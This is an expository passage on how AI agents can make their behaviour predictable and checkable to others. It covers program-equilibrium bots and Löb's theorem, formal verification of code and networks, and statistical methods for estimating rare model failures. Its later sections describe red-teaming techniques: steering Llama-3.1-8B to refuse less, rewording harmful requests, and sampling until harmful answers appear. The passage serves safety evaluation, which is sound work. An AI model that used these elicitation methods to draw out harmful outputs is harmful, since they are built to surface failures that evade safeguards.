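When a is at least 3/4, b must be too, so pirate 2 has to reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. Pirate 2 can then defect in those runs, and to deter him pirate 1 has to reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time. This contradicts the choice of t. Each pirate would have to look deeper than the other without limit, and programs that did this would not halt.

Exactly which outcomes simulating programs can sustain without shared randomness is still an open question.

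### Letting one device run the simulation

Agents can avoid running separate simulations if they all watch the same one. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a device that simulates the whole interaction and shows the result to all the agents before they act. A single simulation does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents that have watched it know they are real and so defect.

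The simulated agents therefore need access to the same device. Each time, the device refuses with a small probability, say 1%, and the agents in front of it have to act at once. Otherwise it first runs another complete simulation, including any further simulations inside that one, and shows the agents everything that happened. An agent can count the simulations below it but not the levels above it. The probability that there are n levels above is

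0.99ⁿ × 0.01

however many simulations it has watched. An agent about to act therefore has only a 1% chance of being the real one. Even if it cares only about the real world, it has a reason to cooperate, because the agents one level up are probably watching.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this setting is equivalent to a repeated game, which gives a folk theorem for any number of players. Some of the equilibria are unfair. For instance, one agent could force another to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovařík and colleagues expect players to use the device only if everyone gains, since each player has to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate. Outcomes worse than the status quo are therefore unlikely, but the gains could still be unfair. Oesterheld told Filan that he has very mixed feelings about folk theorems, because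 they make so many bad outcomes stable too.

A known limit on the number of simulations can also prevent cooperation. If the device never runs more than three, agents in a prisoner's dilemma that have watched three simulations know they are real and defect. Agents that have watched two can then expect defection at the next level whatever they do, so they defect as well, and the same reasoning applies to agents that have watched one or none. An uncertain limit is less harmful, for example if a person must pull a lever for each simulation and will lose patience at some unknown point.

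The device could be a trusted third party. Suppose two donors each want to give generously only if the other does. Each authorises the third party to donate up to $100,000 and submits a program that reads a list of past donations and returns an amount. The third party runs the nested simulations and pays what the outermost programs return. The programs never interact with the outside world, so they cannot distinguish the real run from a simulated one. If they had to log in to the donors' bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems for the simulated runs.

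The algorithm with the shared sequence achieves the same result without a third party. The random numbers decide how deep the simulation goes, as the device's refusals did, and every program reconstructs the same history for itself. Each player therefore needs all the other programs and has to run them. The players also lose some protection against small differences between runs. With a device, everyone watches the same run, so private draws and rounding errors affect all of them alike. If three companies rebuild the history on their own hardware, one changed token could lead one of them to see a defection that the other two don't.

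## Predicting by proof or by reading code

The programs in the last two sections learn about one another by running code. A program can instead read another's code and try to prove what it will do. This requires no random stop, and one proof can cover more inputs than anyone could run. Proof works better for short programs than most people expect, but nobody can yet use it to predict a large language model.

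### A program that waits for a proof

Besides the FairBot that simulates, there is an older program of the same name, which Barasz et al. studied. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It is known as Löbian, after the logician Martin Löb:

```
LöbianFairBot(other):
    if a proof exists that other(LöbianFairBot) = cooperate: return cooperate
    otherwise: return defect
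```

The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are enough to reason about software, because a program's text can be written as a number and its steps as arithmetic. If the axioms prove only true statements, this program never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A program that always defects therefore scores exactly 1 against it, compared with an average of 1.2 against the simulating FairBot at ε = 0.05.

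Two Löbian FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this result is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will find a proof, which looks like the earlier regress. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. Around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

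### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ P for "the axioms prove P", and □P for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

In words, if you can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then you can prove P. This is strange because the quoted sentence sounds harmless for any P. But if P is "0 = 1", axioms that prove the quoted sentence also prove that 0 = 1. So consistent axioms can't prove that they will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

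The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard way to build such sentences. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. Ψ says that □Ψ implies P, so the system can prove P. This gives □Ψ → □P.
2. We assumed that □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
3. That is exactly what Ψ says, so we have just proved Ψ.
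4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ holds, and step 2 gives P.

Let A and B be two Löbian FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages, and let P be "A and B both cooperate". If P had a proof, there would be a proof that B cooperates, so A would cooperate. B would cooperate for the same reason, so P would be true. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the axioms can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, they also prove P, so both programs cooperate.

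The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection. A defects only when it has no proof that B cooperates. A proof that B defects rules out a proof that B cooperates only if the axioms are consistent, and the axioms can't be used to prove their own consistency.

### Limiting the length of the proof

No computer can search through infinitely many proofs, so a real program has to stop somewhere. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the program a limit of k characters and proves a version of the theorem for it. Let □ₙ mean "provable in at most n characters", let p(k) be a statement about k, and let f(k) be a function that grows faster than the logarithm of k. In a proof system designed for efficient checking,

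if ⊢ for all k: □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then ⊢ for all k above some threshold: p(k)

For two FairBots with limit k, p(k) is "both cooperate" and f(k) is k.

The logarithm appears because a single proof of fixed length can cover every large k. Applying that proof to a particular k mostly means writing the number down, and a billion has only 30 binary digits. The limit therefore grows much faster than the proof that must fit within it. Critch also shows that the two programs can have different source code and different limits, as long as both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates.

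If the limit is too small, two programs that would cooperate under a higher limit will defect. From outside, this looks the same as a real refusal, but the owner can raise the limit and see whether the result changes. The theorem does not give a practical value for the threshold, and Critch and colleagues list calculating exact proof lengths as an open problem.

The time the search takes is a more serious concern. The simplest search checks every string of characters in alphabetical order to see whether it is a proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50 alone. Critch and colleagues concede that this is terribly inefficient, but point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. However, a stored proof may not fit a program written in an unexpected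 way. The other player could also supply a proof along with its code. The program can safely accept a proof even from an enemy, because it checks every step.

Finding proofs has also become much easier since 2022. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For program games, Duclaux and colleagues have formalized the theory of length-limited proofs in Lean, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that their automated pipeline writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

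The method also works when the programs act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% for q = 0.95.

### Cooperation that the other side can verify

The Löbian FairBot defects unless it has proof of cooperation. One might expect its mirror image, CupodBot, to get along with others more easily, because it cooperates unless it has proof of defection. These are the outcomes when the limits are large:

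| Opponent | Löbian FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Always defects | Both defect | Both defect |
| Löbian FairBot | Both cooperate | CupodBot cooperates, FairBot defects |
| CupodBot | FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | Both defect |

Two CupodBots defect against each other. A proof that they both defect would make them both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

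The outcome of the game between the Löbian FairBot and CupodBot was an open problem until this year. Duclaux and colleagues solved it by building a proof system in which the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" play identical roles. Swapping the two symbols turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. It also turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite actions. The Löbian FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

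CupodBot loses even though it cooperates, because its cooperation is hard to prove. FairBot would need to prove that CupodBot's proof search will find nothing. Critch and colleagues describe the general pattern as rewarding "legible" cooperation. A program gains nothing by cooperating if its code is too tangled for the other side to verify that it will. An owner who wants partners like FairBot to cooperate with an agent should therefore make the agent cooperate for a reason that is easy to check.

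Like the simulating FairBot, the Löbian one cooperates with programs that always cooperate. Barasz et al. consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot assumes that the axioms are consistent, because otherwise it couldn't show that a Löbian FairBot will fail to find a proof that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with the Löbian FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates and gets 5.

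This is not always an improvement. PrudentBot and the Löbian FairBot both average 3 against the author described earlier, who tosses a coin to choose between CooperateBot and a program that punishes anyone who defects against CooperateBot.

### Proof against simulation

The simulating FairBot, as mentioned earlier, cooperates with programs that search for proofs. Oesterheld shows this with another use of Löb's theorem. Call the simulating FairBot S and the Löbian one L:

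- If S's cooperation is provable, L cooperates, because that is L's rule.
- If L cooperates, S cooperates, because S either cooperates at once or copies L.

Together these imply that if S's cooperation is provable, then S cooperates. By Löb's theorem, S's cooperation is therefore provable, so L finds the proof and both cooperate. S runs L at most once and L's search ends by itself, so there is no chain of simulations, but S needs enough time to simulate L's whole search.

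S sometimes cooperates with a pure defector, so it fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test so that an opponent passes if it defects against a pure defector with probability at least θ, and shows that PrudentBot and S then cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and PrudentBot's author sets θ to 0.99, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.2, while S averages 0.95. Both players wanted to cooperate, and each would have got 3 if they had.

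Critch and colleagues argue that proofs can be more efficient than mutual simulation, because one proof can replace a whole chain of programs simulating each other. The argument is convincing for short programs, but less so when a large neural network determines the counterpart's choice. A completed run of a deterministic program is itself a proof of what the program does, but only on that input.

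### Letting a language model read the code

A language model can also read the code and predict what the program will do, without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public Python library. The model read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to get the correct answer.

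They also tested two disguised versions of the code, because names and comments can reveal a strategy. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often describe the strategy. In the obfuscated version, they replaced every name with a meaningless string. "With reasoning" below means the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The first two models do this without being asked.

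| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with reasoning | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, with reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, without | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop on obfuscated code suggests that the better models follow the logic and don't just recognise familiar names. This matters because a program can easily contain misleading words. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

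The models were significantly less accurate on programs that use random numbers (p < 0.001). Some of this gap may be due to the test, because a strategy that defects 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting, so whether it counts as cooperative depends partly on luck.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But even o4-mini's best result got about 29 of the 239 strategies wrong, on a question that running the script settles almost instantly. Reading is more useful for questions that no single run can settle, such as whether any opponent could make the program defect first. To make the answer checkable, the buyer can ask the model for either such an opponent, to run against the program, or a proof that none exists.

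### What proofs about ordinary software cover

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem demonstrated such proofs at a large scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software.

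That project relies on fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waiting for a crash. Like other kinds of sampling, fuzzing can miss rare inputs that a proof would cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of the small test programs that feed inputs to the libraries exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

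So the proofs don't show that a library computes the right answer, and they don't cover functions that the test programs never call. They also depend on the real machine behaving like the model. A buyer who wants to know that a seller's script never charges more than the agreed price needs a different theorem. Someone has to state that theorem precisely first, which is easy for a short script.

### Why networks are harder

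A programmer usually has a reason for each line of code, which a proof can follow, but nobody chose a network's weights for such reasons. There are also too many cases to check one by one. Each ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 nodes that could be in either state allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Verification tools avoid most of these cases by calculating a range for each node. Suppose that x is between 0 and 1, that two nodes each compute ReLU(x), and that a third subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a tool that keeps only the range of each node, 0 to 1, calculates that the difference is between −1 and 1. Cutting the range of x into ten pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1, but doing the same for 20 inputs would make 10²⁰ cases. Better tools keep track of how nodes are related, but this takes more computation, and the remaining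 errors still tend to grow from layer to layer.

The tools have nevertheless progressed to much larger networks. In 2017, Reluplex handled networks with a few hundred ReLU nodes. By 2022, the field's yearly competition, VNN-COMP, included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights and 13.6 million ReLU nodes. The tools had to decide whether small changes to a given image could change the label the network gave it, and they succeeded in some cases.

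Qwen3-235B, the open model in the repeatability experiment described earlier, has about 1,700 times as many weights as VGG-16. A proof about one image and its close neighbours corresponds to a proof about one prompt and small changes to that prompt's internal representation, but a buyer wants to know how the model would respond to every message that could arrive. The theorem is also hard to state. "Never outputs the number 400" is precise, but a seller's agent can reveal that its lowest price is $400 without writing the number. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also doesn't automatically hold for a model that rounds in BF16.

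Understanding a network can shorten a proof of its accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had learned to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running the model on all of them is enough to prove how accurate it is. But that proof is long, doesn't explain how the model works, and becomes 64 times as long with each extra number.

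Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about the networks' internal workings to write 102 proof strategies, and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it could guarantee. Shorter proofs needed more understanding and usually guaranteed less. More faithful explanations of the network gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. Each one may hardly matter, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst direction. This is one reason ARC looks for estimates that don't have to be proofs, which a later section covers.

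### Committing to readable code

To make an agent predictable to others, its owner could publish a script that makes the decision instead of the network. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recommend this because people can inspect and test code, and sometimes formally verify it, while a network's weights are opaque. They did not formally verify any code themselves.

Writing an agent as a script makes it less flexible. A script for the prisoner's dilemma only has to choose between two actions, but a purchasing script would need a rule for every counteroffer, late delivery and ambiguous sentence in a contract. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, language models rewrote their scripts over ten rounds. The scripts became simpler in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but mostly more complex in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. When the researchers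 simulated competition between types of agent, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Coin Game purely self-interested agents replaced it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative strategies for the Coin Game are harder to express as programs.

An owner can keep most of the flexibility by fixing only the part of the agent that the other side worries about. For example, a seller's network could negotiate freely while a short public script writes the invoice and copies the price from the offer that both sides accepted. A few lines of proof about the script then rule out overcharging, whatever the network outputs. With testing, the buyer needed about 3 million clean runs to be confident that the overcharging rate was below one in a million. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the network's behaviour, such as whether it lies about the quality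 of the goods.

The buyer also has to know that the published script is the one issuing the invoices. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game without readable programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. A seller who can quietly replace the script can make this kind of hidden change, so the two sides might ask a third party they both trust to run it.

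## Estimating failures too rare to appear in test runs

A proof could rule out a rare failure, but nobody can yet write one for a large language model. Testing for rare failures takes many runs, because n runs without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 3/n. Low probability estimation is meant for failures too rare to find this way. It estimates the chance that an input from a stated distribution produces a precisely described output, when plain Monte Carlo sampling would almost always return zero. Having the weights helps because researchers can use them to measure how close each ordinary run came to failing.

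### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Importance sampling uses inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then corrects for having chosen them. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the stated distribution, q(x) its probability in a new distribution that the tester has designed, and F(x) a function that is 1 if x leads to the failure and 0 otherwise. Then

Pr[failure] = Σ p(x) · F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x)

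The tester draws inputs from q, counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, and divides the total by the number of runs. On average, this estimate equals the true failure rate, as long as q gives some probability to every input that can cause a failure.

Suppose the agent can overcharge only on orders that involve both a foreign currency and a partial refund. Each feature appears in one order in 1,000, independently, so one order in a million has both. The tester instead generates orders that have each feature half the time. A quarter of them have both, and each of these gets the ratio 10⁻⁶/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the agent overcharges in 100 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is

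100 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁷

Plain sampling would need 2.5 million runs to produce one overcharge on average.

Suppose the agent also overcharges whenever an order includes a trade-in, which the tester didn't think of and which happens once in 100,000 orders. A thousand runs will probably include no trade-in, so the estimate stays at 4 × 10⁻⁷, about 26 times too low. If one run does include a trade-in but neither of the other features, that run's ratio is about 4, which raises the estimate to 0.4%, nearly 400 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. One warning sign is a total that comes mostly from a few runs with large ratios. But if no run contains the missing kind of failure, the results show no sign of the error, which is a reason to repeat the estimate with a differently designed q.

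The weights help with choosing q. Wu and Hilton use them to calculate gradients, which show roughly how much the score of the unwanted token would rise if a different token stood at each place in the input. Their token-by-token method uses the gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. Their random-walk method changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs that give the unwanted token a high score:

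q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(score(x)/T)

A smaller T concentrates the search on the highest scores. The random walk can find tokens that cause the failure only in combination, combinations that the token-by-token method tends to miss. Once the tester has chosen q, they need only the model's outputs to count the failures.

Importance sampling also produces examples of the failure, which a developer can study or use for training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats finding such examples as a separate task from estimating how often the failure happens.

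### Extrapolating from internal values

If nobody can find an input that causes the failure, importance sampling returns an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding such an input. The tester runs ordinary inputs, records some of the numbers inside the network (its activations), fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the failure.

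The simplest version uses one number per run, the margin, which is the unwanted token's score minus the highest score of any other token. A greedy decoder outputs the unwanted token when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2. Zero is six standard deviations above the average, so if the margins follow a bell curve, the probability of the unwanted token is about one in a billion. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be about 25 in a billion, so a small error in the fit greatly changes the estimate.

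Wu and Hilton's better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), takes the full list of numbers that the network computes just before its output scores in each run. It splits each list into two parts, one that points in a direction that favours the unwanted token and one that contains everything else. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run, and uses the last layer's weights to determine which combinations would produce the token.

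Recombining the parts from different runs turns n runs into n² artificial ones. For example, suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme in one run in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each part will be extreme about 6.5 times, but probably never both in the same run. Among the 4.3 billion recombined runs, both will be extreme in about 43, which gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸.

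That answer is correct only if the two parts are independent. QLD only makes them uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme together. Wu and Hilton found that extra runs improved QLD only up to a point, and that it stayed worse than importance sampling, so more runs couldn't remove the error caused by assuming independence.

### The first comparison

To test these methods, Wu and Hilton needed failures too rare to measure by plain sampling with a small number of runs but common enough to measure with a large number. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and chose up to 256 output tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹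 and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

They scored each estimate with a loss that depends on r, the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

It is zero for a perfect estimate. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, equivalent to plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
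| Bell curve fitted to the margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. Both families beat plain sampling, although the bell-curve method barely did. The token-by-token method got worse as the models got larger, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. None of the methods was precise. Overestimating every probability tenfold would give a loss of 1.40, only slightly better than the best result for the four-layer model.

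The scores also benefited from the true probabilities, which a tester of a real model would not have. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to those probabilities.

They remain interested in activation extrapolation because some failures are impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The cumulant methods in the next section also estimate tail probabilities without searching for failures.

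### Splitting a rare event into common steps

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu run the same test with another method, adaptive multilevel splitting. It writes one tiny probability as a product of much larger ones. If s is the margin and L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels that end at zero, then

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] · Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] · …

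Their version works on the same internal numbers as QLD, taken just before the network's final step:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from the stated distribution, record the internal numbers, and use them to set up a probability distribution for such numbers.
2. Take 2,000 of the recorded lists and calculate the margin for each.
3. Set a level that 40% of them reach. Discard the others, and copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
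4. Change each copy in 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, and reject any step that would take its margin below the level. The copies become different from each other but stay above the level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with higher levels until the level is zero, then multiply the fractions that survived.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 23 levels. Twenty-two factors of 0.4 multiply to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, and a last factor of 0.57 brings the result down to 10⁻⁹. The tester doesn't need to observe anything rare at any level.

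The weak point is the fitted distribution. The steps can lead to internal numbers that no text would produce, or fail to reach numbers that real text does produce. Parulekar and Liu tried curves with different tails on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal distribution. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Only one estimate was that low with the heavier-tailed curve they used in the main experiments, and none were with an even heavier tail.

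Running the method again won't reveal this error. Five repeats of each estimate nearly agreed, even when all of them were far from the truth. A tester should therefore also change the shape of the fitted distribution and check whether the estimate changes.

Splitting is also slower, taking 300 to 400 times as long per estimate as QLD and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

### When underestimates cost more

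Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, without any adjustment based on the true answers, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They could also vary how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. These are the average losses for the four-layer model, which are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Roughly equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
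| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 707 | 538,000 |

Importance sampling, which did best in 2024, comes last in both columns because so many of its raw estimates are zero. (Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug that made QLD look worse in 2024.)

Splitting and QLD swap ranks because they make different errors. Splitting is right on average but sometimes far too low, while QLD is usually too high. Wu and Hilton's loss, which is nearly the same as the one in the right-hand column, penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. An estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of 992, and one 1,000 times too high has a loss of 5.9. Suppose one method overestimates all of ten probabilities by a factor of 30, and another gets nine exactly right and the tenth 1,000 times too low.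 Their average losses are 2.4 and 99. Squared error in powers of ten penalizes both directions equally, and under it the averages are 2.2 and 0.9, so the second method does better.

A buyer who could be ruined by one overcharge should therefore prefer QLD. A buyer who wants to rank several sellers, and would lose good deals to false alarms, has more reason to use splitting. With roughly equal penalties, though, the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model, at 51 and 54. The smallest true probabilities are also uncertain, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four cases in 2³² runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest cases, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model.

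### Whole answers from larger models

All these tests involve single tokens from very small models, and Wu and Hilton concede that a developer could filter out a worrying token. A lie or an unfair contract consists of many tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers from larger open models. It fixes the input and estimates how often randomly sampling the answer's tokens produces a harmful answer.

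With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues make the model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal values. They sample answers from this altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method requires access to the weights to alter the model and a grader to recognise harm. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, their reference figures came from 10,000 samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

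Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and apply splitting to partly written answers. Suppose 100 answers are in progress, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, the method uses the model's internal values to pick out five that may turn harmful; the other 95 seem harmless. It copies the five and drops some of the 95 until there are 50 of each kind. Each group keeps its total weight, so each possibly harmful answer now has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each of the others 0.95/50 = 0.019. The model continues all 100, and after the last checkpoint the estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. A poor grouping makes single estimates unreliable, but they are still correct on average.

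With 1,024 samples per estimate from Llama-3.1-8B, the method's estimates, averaged over five runs, were 14% to 26% away from the reference in three categories of harm. Angell and colleagues' method was 31% to 129% away. These failures were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 4%. On a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best version needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling, while a version that grouped unfinished answers only by the grader's score needed more than twice as many. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the probability being estimated.

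If the tester later widens the definition of failure, this approach can reuse the same samples and still give a correct estimate on average. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the threshold at which a story counted as toxic. With reused samples, the three versions of splitting that used internal values estimated the probability of failure under the broadest definition to within about 2%. The two importance sampling methods, whose samples had concentrated on the original kind of failure, underestimated it by about 60%.

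### Forecasting from a smaller set of queries

Testers can use a sample of queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by calculating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it contains the unwanted output. This probability is useful even if the output never appears in testing, because it distinguishes a query that fails once in a million tries from one that fails once in a trillion.

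Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the top scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is above 10⁻⁸ for one query in 100 and above 10⁻⁶ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten in the number of queries. The probability should then be above 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one query in 10,000 and above about 10⁻³·⁴, or 4 in 10,000, for one in 100,000.

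The method does not use the network's internal values. One run gives the probability of an exact output that the tester specifies, but finding the probability of a broader behaviour, such as "gives useful instructions", requires repeated sampling or an estimate like that of Angell and colleagues.

In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their worst-query forecasts for misuse, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have missed by much more. Of these forecasts, 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

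The line can also bend where the sample is too small to show it. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the same method underestimated the highest score in the larger set for all eleven models tested on toxic prompts from real conversations. One possible cause is that the sample is missing a dangerous kind of prompt. If that kind makes up one prompt in 100 million, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion real ones will include about 100. The paper fine-tunes the model to make forecasts from small samples more accurate, which only someone who controls the model's training can do.

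### Rare inputs and unanticipated ones

If whoever wrote the stated distribution didn't anticipate an input, that input has zero probability there, whereas a rare input has a small one. Importance sampling multiplies every failure by p(x), so an input with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the estimate, even if the network fails on it. QLD and multilevel splitting start from runs on the stated distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. More runs can improve an estimate for rare inputs, but they can't account for situations that the distribution leaves out.

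A correct estimate can quickly become outdated if the agent's inputs change. Suppose that a seller's agent reveals its lowest price whenever a message contains a customs code, a table of quantities and a request for a reply in French. If each of these appears independently in one message in 1,000, the failure rate is one in a billion. If a purchasing platform then introduces a template that contains all three, and 1% of messages use it, the failure rate rises to 1%, ten million times the estimate, although the agent's weights have not changed.

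A much smaller change can have a similar effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. For one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries. For the worst rewording, the estimate was 28%. The lower figure is too small to check by plain sampling, but the higher one alone shows that an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

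A tester can partly protect against such shifts by making the stated distribution broad. As with the earlier bound for shifted inputs, the failure rate in any situation it includes is at most the overall failure rate divided by that situation's probability.

Suppose the tester assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to messages from unfamiliar purchasing software, and the overall failure rate is one in a billion. The agent can then fail on at most one in 100,000 of those messages on average. It could still fail every time on a template that makes up a tiny part of the group, so the tester has to assign probabilities to specific situations as well as broad categories.

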